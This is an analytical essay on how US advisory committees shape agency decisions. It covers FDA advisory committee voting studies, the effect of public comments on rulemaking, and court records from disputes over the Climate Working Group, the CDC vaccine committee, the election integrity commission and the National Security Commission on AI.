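The FDA can ignore a committee's vote but usually follows it. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 meetings of the agency's drug committees from 2010 to 2021. Of the 298 votes that could be compared with a later FDA action, the agency followed 262, or 88%.

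Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019), in *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions*, found somewhat less agreement. The FDA departed from the committee's recommendation in 22% of the 376 meetings they studied from 2008 to 2015. Both rates leave out the many meetings that had no vote. *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, published by RAPS, a professional society for people who work on drug regulation, counts 759 meetings in those years, of which only 404 had voting questions.

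The two papers seem to contradict each other about who is stricter. Zhang and colleagues report that when the FDA disagreed with a committee, it took the more restrictive line 75% of the time. Daval and colleagues report that it was usually the more permissive. Most of the difference probably comes from how long the researchers waited before counting. Daval and colleagues counted twice for new drugs:

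| | One year after the vote | By November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved after a yes vote | 127 of 149 | 142 of 147 |
| Not approved after a no vote | 58 of 66 | 40 of 60 |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 22 of 30 | 5 of 25 |

After one year the FDA was the stricter party in 73% of disagreements, very close to Zhang's figure. It later approved more drugs, including some that the committees had voted against. Among approved drugs, the median time to approval was 74 days for those with a yes vote and 700 days for those with a no vote. A company can run another trial in 700 days, so a late approval doesn't always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the FDA seldom consulted them again. It returned six rejected drugs to a committee, which voted yes each time, and approved twenty others on which the only vote was a no.

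Stéphane Lavertu and David Weimer studied the size as well as the direction of the majority in FDA advisory committee votes on drugs and devices from 1997 to 2006. According to the summary in the IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Building Public Trust in Scientific Decisionmaking Through Expert Advisory Committees*, the larger the share of members who voted for a product, the more likely the FDA was to approve it and the sooner it did so. This could be because the agency learned from its advisers' expertise, or because good products impressed both the advisers and the agency.

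### Agreement without influence

If two bodies each approve 85% of applications and decide independently, both would approve 72.25% of applications (0.85 × 0.85) and both would reject 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15), so they would agree on 74.5% by chance. An agency whose decisions match its committee's advice three-quarters of the time may therefore not be influenced by that advice.

The same calculation for the FDA's new drugs gives a lower baseline, because its committees vote against approval more often. They supported 147 of the 207 drugs in the later count (71%), and the FDA approved 162 (78%). If the votes and decisions were unrelated, they would agree for about 62% of the drugs. They actually agreed for 88%, so the committees' votes and the agency's decisions are connected in some way.

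The committee and the agency might agree simply because they study the same clinical trials. In a hypothetical case, 70% of drugs have strong data and 30% have weak data, and the two groups each independently approve 95% of the strong drugs and 10% of the weak ones. They would agree on 90.5% of the strong drugs and 82% of the weak ones, or 88% overall. These inputs are plausible for competent reviewers, and they reproduce the real agreement rate without either group influencing the other.

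Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the agreement. The committee may persuade the FDA, its members may be good at predicting what the FDA was going to do anyway, or the FDA may organise the meeting to favour the decision it wants. In the last case the agency influences the committee, and agreement could reach 100% without the advice changing anything. An agreement rate can't show which explanation is correct, however many meetings it covers. NAIAC's list of adopted recommendations has the same problem and covers far fewer cases.

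### What the agency asks

FDA staff write the questions on which a committee votes, and the questions differ a lot. The IBM Center report, by two of the researchers behind the 2023 study, prints several of them. For the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, staff listed findings in the drug's favour and then asked whether it was reasonable to treat one of its two main trials as the primary evidence that it worked. Few people would call this wording neutral, but no member voted yes, ten voted no and one was uncertain. The FDA still approved the drug in 2021.

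A slanted question doesn't always sway a panel of specialists who have read the data, which fits survey research suggesting that wording has the most effect on people without firm views. Panels may find it harder to resist a change in the options. On the cancer drug olaparib, the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the results supported accelerated approval or whether the decision should wait for a further trial. Eleven of thirteen members preferred to wait. In the terms of Romer and Rosenthal's model, the fallback was a comfortable one, because a no vote meant delay rather than rejection. Some of the eleven might have voted yes if the only alternative had been rejection. The FDA approved the drug before that trial's results came out.

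The committee on eteplirsen, a drug for a muscle-wasting disease, voted on two questions on the same day, using the same data. Five of thirteen members agreed that the drug raised a key protein to a level reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but only three agreed that the main clinical study was substantial evidence that the drug worked. The questions applied different legal standards, so the gap isn't purely a framing effect, but it does show that whoever picks the standard can change votes without changing anyone's view of the drug.

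No researcher seems to have measured how much the wording of questions matters across many meetings. Daval and colleagues list varying wording among the weaknesses of their data and suggest it for future study. People in the industry already assume the effect exists, and the trade publication Pink Sheet's *Advisory Semantics* (2014) collected advice for companies on how to keep confusing questions from derailing a meeting. *Difficulty With Binary Voting Among FDA Oncology Advisory Committee Members* comes closer to a measurement. Its researchers sorted the cancer committee's voting questions from 2008 to 2022 by type and recorded when members said they had struggled to choose between yes and no. This method can identify questions that members found awkward, but not how they would have answered differently worded ones.

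A split-sample test on a single committee wouldn't help much. FDA panels typically have about fifteen voting members, and with only seven or eight people in each half, even a large wording effect would be hard to distinguish from chance. An agency would have to repeat the test over dozens of meetings. Other agencies use other forms of voting. Medicare's evidence committee scores its confidence in a claim from 1 to 5, so members can express doubt. The federal vaccine committee votes on the text of a recommendation. In 2021 an official read out proposed wording on a dengue vaccine and the members passed it 14 to 0. Unless someone offers an amendment, this procedure resembles the single proposal in the agenda-setter model.

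### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until August 2007, members of FDA committees voted aloud, one after another, each giving reasons. The chair chose who went first. Since then, all members have voted at the same moment by pressing a button and explained their votes afterwards. The agency switched because it worried about herding, in which people copy earlier voters instead of using their own judgement.

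Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used the change to estimate how much herding there had been. For *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (2018), they collected more than ten thousand individual votes from before and after the switch and fitted a model in which each expert forms a private view of the drug and may give weight to the votes already cast. The later version, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), estimates that about half of panelists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9% of votes cast in sequence were herd votes. The second number is much smaller, presumably because panelists who were willing to follow often already agreed with the earlier votes.

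On a panel of fifteen, 9% is one or two votes, which could decide a close question but wouldn't overturn a lopsided result. The chair's choice of first speaker could therefore have mattered when the panel was closely divided. The estimate also depends on the model's assumptions about how experts reason, because nobody can observe a member's private view, and different assumptions might yield a different share.

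*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* offers a rival explanation from the transcripts. Its data cover 563 meetings and 1,091 voting questions from 1999 to 2016. About 45% of questions ended in a unanimous vote before the switch, and 26% did afterwards. Herding would produce that drop, but the discussions before the vote also changed. Members asked each other more questions, shared the speaking time more equally and covered more subjects, as measured by how widely the words in each transcript spread across different meanings. Once the analysis accounted for this wider discussion, the direct effect of the voting method fell by more than half and was no longer statistically significant. The paper's explanation is that people who expect to hear others vote first can put less effort into the discussion than people who must vote blind.

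Every committee switched on the same day, so the researchers had no unchanged group for comparison. Also in 2007, the FDA Amendments Act required the agency to send drugs with new active ingredients to a committee or explain why not. Committees may therefore have faced a different mix of drugs after that year, and more difficult cases would by themselves produce fewer unanimous votes. The researchers also found that drugs recommended under the new system were less likely to need a later safety warning or withdrawal. This is encouraging, though there has been less time for problems with newer drugs to emerge.

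*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?*, a smaller study of a heart-device panel from 1997 to 2005, found that members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. This doesn't fit a simple account of herding, in which later speakers follow earlier ones and so end up in the majority. However, the study included only meetings with a dissenting minority, which excludes any meeting where everyone went along with the group. Speaking order mattered even when votes were simultaneous, so having members vote at the same time doesn't remove the influence a chair has through choosing who speaks first.

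### Who gets a seat

The FDA appoints about half the voting members of each drug panel for the particular meeting. Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*, counted 658 temporary and 657 permanent voting members across 88 meetings and worked out what each group would have recommended alone. The temporary members' majority matched the FDA's eventual decision in 77 meetings and the permanent members' majority in 71, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the temporary members' majority disagreed with the agency, it favoured keeping a drug available in nine of eleven cases, compared with ten of seventeen for the permanent members' majority.

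Those last counts are too small to support firm conclusions. It is more informative that in 18 of the 88 meetings, only one of the two groups matched the FDA. So in roughly a fifth of meetings, a committee of only permanent members might have given different advice from a committee of only temporary members on the same question and evidence. Newham and Midjord also found that temporary members were more prone to herding, which would make sense for people who are new to the committee and perhaps less confident in their own judgment.

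Money has attracted more research than appointment status, with less agreement. The IBM Center report summarises several studies of panelists with financial ties to drug companies:

- A study of meetings from 2001 to 2004 found a weak link between members' conflicts of interest and their votes, too weak to change any outcome.
- Genevieve Pham-Kanter's larger study, of 1997 to 2011, found that members with ties only to the company whose product was under review tended to vote for it. Members with ties to that company and to its competitors voted like everyone else.
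- James Cooper and Joseph Golec found that members with conflicts voted for approval 65.3% of the time and members without them 62.3%. Patient representatives were considerably more favourable to new drugs than independent experts, and consumer representatives less.

Cooper and Golec's *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* finds that conflicts are associated with slightly more votes for approval under the FDA's narrow measure, but with significantly fewer under a broader one. A plausible explanation is that an expert who works with many firms isn't loyal to any of them. Critics of an AI committee would usually just count the members with industry ties, which doesn't distinguish that expert from one who depends on a single company. Zhang and colleagues found that neither members' conflicts nor statements by public speakers made the FDA more likely to depart from its committee's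 advice.

In June 2026, the Associated Press article *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, 2026) described a meeting on whether to ease restrictions on several peptides, unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. FDA staff raised internal concerns about conflicts of interest the week before the meeting, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. The panel then narrowly backed broader use of four peptides despite little evidence that they were safe or worked, as *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) reported. The votes were close enough that a few different members might have reversed the result. Nobody can say how they would have voted, and one meeting isn't a statistical finding, but the events are what one would expect if the choice of members had decided the outcome.

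Outside the FDA, the best-known study of appointments is by Steven Balla and John Wright (2001), on the National Drinking Water Advisory Council, which advises the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They found that the balance of interests on the council reflected the balance among the groups that had been active when Congress debated drinking water. They argue that Congress uses such committees to keep an agency in contact with the interests that shaped the law. This complicates FACA's requirement of balance, since a committee can reproduce an imbalance already present in the legislature. The study covers only one council, and it explains who got seats but not whether the council's advice changed any rule.

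Adam Chalmers, and separately Anne Rasmussen and Vlad Gross, studied which organisations gain access to the expert groups that advise the European Commission, the body that drafts EU law. Studies like these need to compare the organisations that got seats with those that wanted them. If companies hold 60% of the seats, that looks like favouritism if they were 30% of the organisations that wanted one, but unremarkable if they were 60%. Even with a good comparison, the share of seats measures only access, since a company can attend every meeting without winning any arguments.

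### Influence before there is a draft

When a US agency writes a regulation, it normally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone, considers them and then issues a final rule. Researchers like this process because they can compare the proposal, the comments and the final text. But the proposal is already a draft that someone has worked on for months or years.

Alexander Love (2026) examined 854 federal rules issued from 2017 to 2023. He found that roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

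Two-thirds of the cited comments were followed by no change, but some of these may have supported the proposal, in which case no change was the right response. In the remaining third, the agency may have intended to make the change anyway. A citation alone therefore isn't evidence that an agency listened, and the same caution applies to a thank-you in a government's response to an AI consultation.

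In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) used software to break EPA proposals into individual obligations, such as a reporting duty or a deadline, and to match comments to the obligations they discussed. Their sample has 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings and 12,243 proposed obligations. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. The gap is smaller within individual rules, because some rules attract both many comments and many revisions. The within-rule data are compatible with a sizeable effect of comments on revisions or with none.

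Their more striking result is that most revisions fell on obligations that no commenter in the sample had mentioned. Opposition didn't seem to matter much either. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations that drew at least one opposing comment and 68.3% of those that drew at least one supporting comment. Fan and Yao chose rules that had received a lot of attention, and their software could not reliably distinguish changes of wording from changes of substance, so the details may change. The results still suggest that the EPA rewrites a good deal of its own text for reasons that the public comments don't explain.

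*When Will They Listen?* gives a more favourable figure for rules with large economic effects, with agencies making changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. Agencies did so more than half the time when a commenter only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when the commenter wanted a different policy. A consultation can therefore produce many visible edits while the drafters' main choices stay the same.

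Other studies find influence earlier. Keith Naughton and colleagues (2009) studied cases where the US Department of Transportation asked for comments before publishing any proposal, and found that these comments could affect what it later proposed. Susan Webb Yackee (2012) studied private lobbying in the same period and found that it helped groups get subjects onto an agency's agenda and also keep them off, which is gatekeeping. Private contacts leave poor records, so research on them relies partly on what participants remember, and lobbyists have reasons to overrate their success.

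*The Federal Advisory Committee System* (Gage, 1977) describes a committee that advised the US Coast Guard on oil tankers. All its members came from the oil and shipping industries or the federal government. It recommended against requiring double bottoms on large tankers, and the Coast Guard put its recommendations almost directly into a proposed rule. Anyone who commented after that was arguing against a text that was already written. Copied text is better evidence of influence than any agreement rate, but a single case doesn't show how often this happens.

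Love's result fits the early-influence studies. If agencies settle the main questions before they publish, few comments will change the binding text. The result could also mean that outsiders have little influence at any stage. The early-influence studies make the first explanation more likely, but they cover different agencies and years, and their samples are much smaller than Love's.

### Remits and consultation formats

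There is less statistical work on remits, partly because many governments never write one down in a comparable form. Sweden is an exception. A government there that wants a reform examined appoints a commission of inquiry and gives it a written directive that sets out the questions to answer, the limits to respect and a deadline. The commission publishes its report, and the government sends it out for comment before deciding. Political scientists in the Nordic countries have studied directives, along with the choice of members and staff, as ways for governments to control commissions. A government can use a directive to keep a commission from considering whether to do something by asking it only to work out how.

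Researchers can compare a directive, which is dated, with the commission's conclusions. As with agreement between the FDA and its committees, a close match proves little by itself, because a government may ask for a plan because the evidence for it is good. Supplementary directives are more promising. The Swedish government can change a commission's remit while the work is under way, and if the commission changes course straight afterwards, researchers can compare its work before and after the change with the same members.

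In related work, Adriana Bunea has studied whether the European Commission's design of its stakeholder consultations reinforces or reduces bias in who takes part. The design includes whether anyone may reply or only organisations that the Commission invites. Neither choice is obviously fairer. An open call mostly attracts those with staff to write a response, while an invitation list can correct that imbalance or make it worse, depending on who draws it up. The effect of the format is also hard to isolate. If officials open up the consultations they expect to go smoothly and restrict the contentious ones, open consultations will look better than they are.

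### Choosing when to ask

Nearly all of this research has a selection problem, because agencies decide which questions go to a committee and can base that decision on the answer they expect. This selection is also part of the subject for anyone studying steering groups, because deciding not to ask a committee is a use of agenda control.

The FDA's commissioner can choose whether to convene a drug committee and what to put on its agenda. Committees reviewed 59% of the new drugs the agency approved in 2011, but only 6% in 2021. RAPS's *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval* reports that researchers who traced the decline asked whether the agency has stable, transparent criteria for referring a drug. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a 2026 literature review, treats the decline as a sign that the FDA is strategic about when it seeks advice.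 Daval and colleagues are more cautious and mention the cost of meetings and the pandemic as other possible causes. But they also cite a case in which the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population, and the agency authorised it a few months later without calling the committee back.

An agency can raise or lower its agreement rate with a committee by choosing which decisions to bring to it. Suppose an agency expects its committee to agree with it on 95% of easy decisions and 55% of hard ones, and has equal numbers of each. If it consults on everything, the two will agree 75% of the time. If it consults only on the easy decisions, the rate is 95%, and if only on the hard ones, 55%. The committee is equally influential in all three cases. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, writes that observers often see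 the agency calling on a panel when a case is scientifically or politically difficult, which would make 88% agreement more impressive. The booster decision suggests that the agency avoids panels in such cases. Nobody knows the mix of easy and hard cases, so the 88% doesn't measure how much committees matter.

Six rejected drugs won a favorable vote when they returned to a committee. Perhaps the companies had produced better data, or perhaps the FDA asked again only when it was confident of the answer. A second vote would have been most informative for the twenty drugs that the FDA approved without asking again.

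Comparisons within a single meeting are much more reliable, because every member has the same question and the same briefing papers. The split between temporary and permanent members and Pham-Kanter's finding about members with ties to one company both come from such comparisons. Together they are the best statistical evidence that the choice of members can change a committee's advice, but they don't show that it changes policy.

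The finding on the voting reform is nearly as robust. The FDA imposed the reform on all committees at once, so no chair could adopt it only for convenient cases, and the fall in unanimous votes is too large to put down to chance. It is unclear how much of the fall came from the reform and how much from a different mix of drugs. Love's two-thirds figure holds up for a different reason: it describes what agencies did with comments and doesn't depend on a causal claim. The weakest results are those on how often a government follows its advisers and how many seats an industry holds, which are also the ones that advisory bodies and their critics quote most often.

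## Court records from US federal advisory committees

Statistical studies are limited to votes, rosters and published texts. A lawsuit can also force the release of internal documents, such as an email in which an official tells a group what to write about, or a draft that some members never saw. Court records are therefore the best evidence of how a steering group gets its way, but they are almost useless for judging how often it does, because only the few committees that someone with lawyers already distrusted end up in court. Plaintiffs also choose which documents to publicise, and a government that wins on a technicality may never have to release any.

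Four disputes since 2017, all at least partly under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, have produced useful records, though three are unrelated to AI.

### The Climate Working Group

In 2009 the EPA found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions, and in 2025 the Trump administration set out to repeal it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five researchers who question mainstream climate science (John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer) to review the evidence. The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists working on the next National Climate Assessment. The five met in secret at least 18 times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The Energy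 Department kept their report private until 29 July 2025, the day the EPA proposed the repeal. The proposal cited the report 22 times.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the five were an advisory committee and should have worked in public with a balanced membership. The government soon disbanded the group and said that this made the case moot. It also argued that the Act did not apply because the members had merely "assembled to exchange facts or information" with an official. In September 2025, Judge William Young found that the Act probably did apply. By December the Justice Department had stopped contesting the merits of the claim against the Energy Department, as Clark (2025) reported in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. Young gave the Energy Department two weeks to hand over the group's records.

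The emails show who set the remit. The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes several from April 2025:

- On 14 April a political appointee at the Energy Department sent the members the passages of the Clean Air Act that underlie the endangerment finding, to help them with "targeting your work".
- On 19 April an official told them that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to that finding. The official added that the EPA's team wanted the document to carry the Energy Department's brand.
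- On 21 April one member circulated an essay and recommended it as an explanation of why the administration might prefer to act without a science paper.
- On 24 April an official wrote that the EPA had agreed to wait for the report and include it in its rulemaking, and that a new, rushed deadline would come from the EPA. A member had suggested working more closely with the lawyers who were drafting the rule.

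The Environmental Defense Fund was a plaintiff and chose these excerpts, but it gives the record number of each one, so anyone can check them against the full files. They show that the agency narrowed the question before the five scientists had written their report. The scientists knew which legal finding their work was for, which statute it had to fit and whose timetable they were on. They might have covered other ground if they had been asked to assess climate change in general.

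The group also can't have caused the decision to reopen the finding, though it supplied a scientific argument for repealing it. In its account of the final rule, EPA (2026) states that its head, Lee Zeldin, recommended reconsidering the finding on 19 February 2025 and announced the reconsideration on 12 March, but the emails to the five scientists date from April.

Young wrote in his 30 January 2026 ruling that the group "was not exempt" from the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares* (2026). He held that it had given the Energy Department substantive policy advice, which is more than an exchange of facts. But he dismissed the EPA from the suit because he saw no persuasive evidence that it had broken the Act, and he refused to stop the Energy Department from using the report or keeping it online.

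The EPA repealed the endangerment finding thirteen days later. It said in a footnote to the final rule that it was not relying on the group's May draft or July report "for any aspect of this final action". It also dropped the alternative argument that the report had supported, under which Zeldin would have made a new scientific finding. Officials told supporters that the repeal would have no science-based justification, according to people on the call interviewed for *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2026).

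The EPA also bases the final rule on three other arguments. It argues that the Clean Air Act covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, that Congress must clearly authorise such a major policy, and that the vehicle standards are futile. The agency estimates that ending all greenhouse gas emissions from American vehicles would lower global temperature in 2100 by only about 0.037°C.

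The group had no visible influence on the final decision. The EPA reached the result it had proposed, for reasons that did not come from the five scientists. The case is much better evidence that an agency can commission the advice it wants than that such advice changes policy.

The lawsuit may have had more effect on the rule's reasoning than the report did. The EPA's explanation is that its reading of the law made the science unnecessary and that some commenters had raised concerns about the report. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that scientific opposition and the court's decision had made relying on the report legally risky. The January ruling probably came too late to prompt a rewrite, but the EPA had known since September that the Energy Department was likely to lose.

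The report shaped what people argued about during the consultation. More than 85 scientists wrote a 459-page rebuttal, and the National Academy of Sciences prepared a new report while the comment period was open. The EPA declined to respond to comments on the arguments it had dropped, because they were outside the scope of the final rule. Some of the most expert work in a consultation that drew about 572,000 written comments therefore went into rebutting arguments the agency no longer made. The EPA also updated its modelling on the futility argument after the comments had come in. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, environmental and health groups and 24 state attorneys general petitioned the EPA to reconsider in April 2026, partly because the public had no chance to comment on technical analyses done after the deadline.

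The emails also came out too late for most purposes. The Environmental Defense Fund sent them to the EPA in January 2026 and asked it to withdraw the proposal (Bloomberg Law, *Green Group Moves to Quash Upcoming Endangerment Rule*, 2026), but the EPA did not consider comments that arrived after 22 September 2025. If the Energy Department had followed the Act, the public would have had the group's papers while the group was still working.

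Accounts of the EPA's role still conflict. The agency told Inside Climate News for *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report* that it "did not engage at all" with the group, which is hard to reconcile with emails about the EPA's deadlines and branding preferences. However, the published excerpts contain Energy Department officials' accounts of what the EPA wanted and no message from the EPA itself.

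### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines since 1964. Its advice has unusual legal weight because, once the CDC's director adopts a recommendation, insurers must cover the vaccine at no cost to the patient, and Medicaid must cover it too.

According to the government's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (Woodward and Zorn, 2026), the committee relies heavily on its work groups. These subcommittees review the evidence and present it to the full committee, which votes in public, and the director then adopts, modifies or rejects the result. The work groups also draft the language on which the full committee votes, according to Judge Brian Murphy's *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) in the same case. Outside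 medical organisations (liaisons) had members on the work groups and helped to review the clinical evidence. Like other subcommittees, the work groups can generally meet in private.

In 2025 Kennedy, the health secretary, changed the committee, its work groups and some of the policy they worked on:

| Date | What changed | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 27 May 2025 | CDC told to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children | Kennedy, without consulting the committee |
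| 9 to 11 June | All 17 members dismissed and the first replacements named | Kennedy |
| June | Recommendations against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative | New committee |
| By 1 August | Liaison organisations removed from the work groups | Kennedy |
| September | COVID vaccination changed from routine to an individual decision | New committee |
| December | Hepatitis B vaccination made an individual decision for babies whose mothers test negative, by 8 votes to 3 | New committee |
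| 5 January 2026 | Routine childhood vaccinations cut from seventeen to eleven | CDC's director, on the advice of three other agency heads |

The new committee reversed several positions within six months, although the law and the committee's stated purpose had barely changed. This supports the view that members matter, and it comes close to a comparison that consultations seldom allow, between different members working under the same law and purpose.

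Researchers can learn very little about the work groups from it, though. The liaisons were removed after the June vote, so their removal can't explain that vote. By September both the committee and the work groups had changed, and nobody can separate the effects of the two changes. Doing so would require the same voting members to receive evidence and proposed wording from two differently composed work groups.

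The new members' own influence is also uncertain, because Kennedy had ordered a similar change on COVID vaccines in May, before any of them joined the committee. When advisers agree with the person who has just appointed them, that person may only be using the appointments to carry out an existing plan.

Controlling a committee's agenda and drafts gives much influence only if the decision-maker needs the committee. The January schedule is the clearest sign of how little ACIP mattered once officials had another way to change the recommendations. In December President Trump had directed the health department to bring American recommendations closer to those of other developed countries. The heads of the National Institutes of Health, the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare then made the recommendations, and Jim O'Neill, as the CDC's director, adopted them. ACIP had no part in this, although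 the supporting assessment cited some of its September and December votes. The largest change of the period bypassed a committee whose members Kennedy had chosen himself.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and later added new claims. The government argued that the schedule was a set of recommendations that courts could not review, and that the CDC's general power to assist and advise the states let it change the schedule without consulting ACIP. When Murphy asked whether a court could review a CDC policy of encouraging people to catch measles, the government's lawyer said it could not. The government also maintained that the committee's new appointees all had advanced degrees and came from a wide range of clinical and research backgrounds.

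On 16 March 2026 Murphy ruled that the plaintiffs were likely to succeed in their challenges to both the schedule and the committee. He reasoned that because Congress had named ACIP in laws on insurance, Medicaid and veterans' care, the CDC had to at least consider its advice before changing the schedule. He also found that the committee probably violated the requirement of fair balance. Only six of its fifteen members appeared to have meaningful experience with vaccines, including the two newest, whose qualifications he assumed for the purposes of the motion. The government had offered little evidence beyond the short biographies on the committee's website, and Murphy acknowledged that a fuller record might show more expertise.

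The judge's finding about the committee's balance depended a lot on procedure. Selecting members normally took about two years. The CDC invited nominations widely and required a CV and letters of recommendation, and an internal steering committee reviewed the applicants and weighed the mix of specialties. Kennedy must have chosen his first replacements in under four months, because he only became secretary in February 2025, and the department published no call for nominations in the Federal Register. The government did not explain why it departed from the usual process. The judge could measure that departure because the committee had a written membership balance plan. Federal regulations stopped requiring such plans in December 2025, so future plaintiffs may have less to compare an appointment process with.

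Kennedy had called the liaisons "special interest groups", in effect alleging capture, but the court did not examine that allegation. The groups do have an interest as well as expertise. The injuries that persuaded Murphy to act included the unpaid time doctors would now spend counselling patients about vaccines that used to be routine. This doesn't show that the liaisons slanted the evidence, and removing them also removed people who could check the work of those who remained. Murphy also declined to decide whether Kennedy had exerted undue influence over the committee or whether its votes were unreasonable.

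Murphy suspended the January schedule, thirteen appointments and every vote the new committee had taken. Neither side had asked him to suspend all thirteen appointments. The plaintiffs wanted an order against further meetings, while the government wanted the court to suspend only as many members as needed to restore balance. The suspensions left the committee with two members and no quorum.

The government appealed only the suspension of the thirteen members, leaving the old vaccine schedule in force. Woodward and Zorn argue that an appointment has no legal effect of its own, because any harm comes from the director's later decision to adopt a recommendation. If courts accept this, people who object to a committee's membership may have to wait to sue until its advice becomes policy. Woodward and Zorn also object that the judge effectively vetted each member himself, and warn that other courts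 could do the same with advisory committees across the government.

The appeals court seemed sceptical of the order at its hearing on 6 October 2026. Chief Judge David Barron said the order didn't explain why the law allowed the lower-court judge to block the appointees, and that it was hard to know what harm the block was meant to address (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* also described a judge who could not tell what authority the order rested on. These doubts concern the remedy rather than the finding of imbalance, but the court could restore the members without ruling on that finding.

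The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. The effects went beyond the disputed vaccines. The FDA had recently approved a flu vaccine that did well in tests on older adults, but Stobbe (2026) reported in *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* that the CDC's process for recommending vaccines had stalled. On 10 November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) still described the policy questions as open. The committee's remit is also in dispute, and critics fear a new charter would let Kennedy restrict vaccine access further, according to CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*. The court could suspend the new committee's advice, but it did not bring back the old members or the liaisons.

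### The election integrity commission

President Trump set up the Presidential Advisory Commission on Election Integrity in May 2017, after claiming that millions of people had voted illegally in 2016. Vice President Mike Pence chaired it, and the vice-chair, Kansas Secretary of State Kris Kobach, led much of the work. In November 2017 one of its members, Maine's Democratic secretary of state Matthew Dunlap, sued the commission, complaining that he had been left out of its planning and could not get its working papers.

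Dunlap's case is unusual because he was a member of the commission. The commission had members from both parties, but Dunlap argued that a smaller group decided what it would do, and that he could not contribute to an agenda he had not seen. The government replied, in substance, that a member was entitled to the material sent to the whole commission, but not to everything his colleagues and the staff had written to each other.

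On 22 December 2017 Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly ordered the commission to give Dunlap the substantive documents he needed to participate fully. She relied on a 1999 appeals court decision in favour of Victoria Cummock, a member of a commission on aviation security who had also been refused information. The order excluded some emails, such as routine scheduling messages.

Trump dissolved the commission twelve days later. The government then argued that Dunlap had nothing left to participate in, but in June 2018 the judge ordered it to hand over the documents. Without that second ruling, an administration could have avoided disclosure by closing the committee.

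Dunlap published the papers in August 2018. They included a report outline with headings for evidence of voter fraud but no text beneath them. He concluded that the commission's purpose had been to validate the president's claims. Kobach rejected this, pointing to more than a thousand fraud convictions since 2000, and said the commission had seen thousands of possible cases of double voting.

The blank sections are fairly weak evidence, because most unfinished reports have gaps and the commission had met only twice. The headings are stronger evidence, since somebody had chosen the report's topics before the commission had discussed any findings. But the commission issued no report and made no recommendations, so its organisers' control of the agenda produced no policy.

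The case shows members of other committees that a seat is of little use without the working papers. A member can sometimes get them, but Dunlap needed a lawsuit and about eight months, and by then there were no meetings left at which he could use them.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018 to advise the President and Congress. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, which included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. The commission worked mostly in private at first. In September 2019, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, sued to get the commission's records and open its meetings.

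In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was an agency under freedom-of-information law, so the public could request its records. The government then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. If the court had agreed, the commission could have kept its meetings closed. On 1 June 2020 McFadden held that it could be both. The commission held its first public plenary meeting in July, and in March 2021 it approved its final report in an open session.

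The EPIC ruling opened the plenary meetings to the public, but much of the preparation took place in working groups. Groups of commissioners worked with staff on subjects such as research, military and intelligence uses of AI, the workforce, and international competition and cooperation, and developed proposals for the full commission to adopt. As subcommittees, they could normally continue to meet in private. The public could therefore see the votes but less of how the options had been chosen.

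Unlike the other three bodies, this one can point to a good deal of legislation. Several provisions of the defence act for 2021 resembled the commission's recommendations:

- The commission had proposed a national resource to give researchers computing power and data. Congress set up a task force to plan one.
- It had asked for the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to report directly to the Secretary of Defense. Congress had it report to the deputy secretary.
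- It had recommended a high-level steering committee on emerging technology. Congress allowed the Secretary of Defense to create one but didn't require it.

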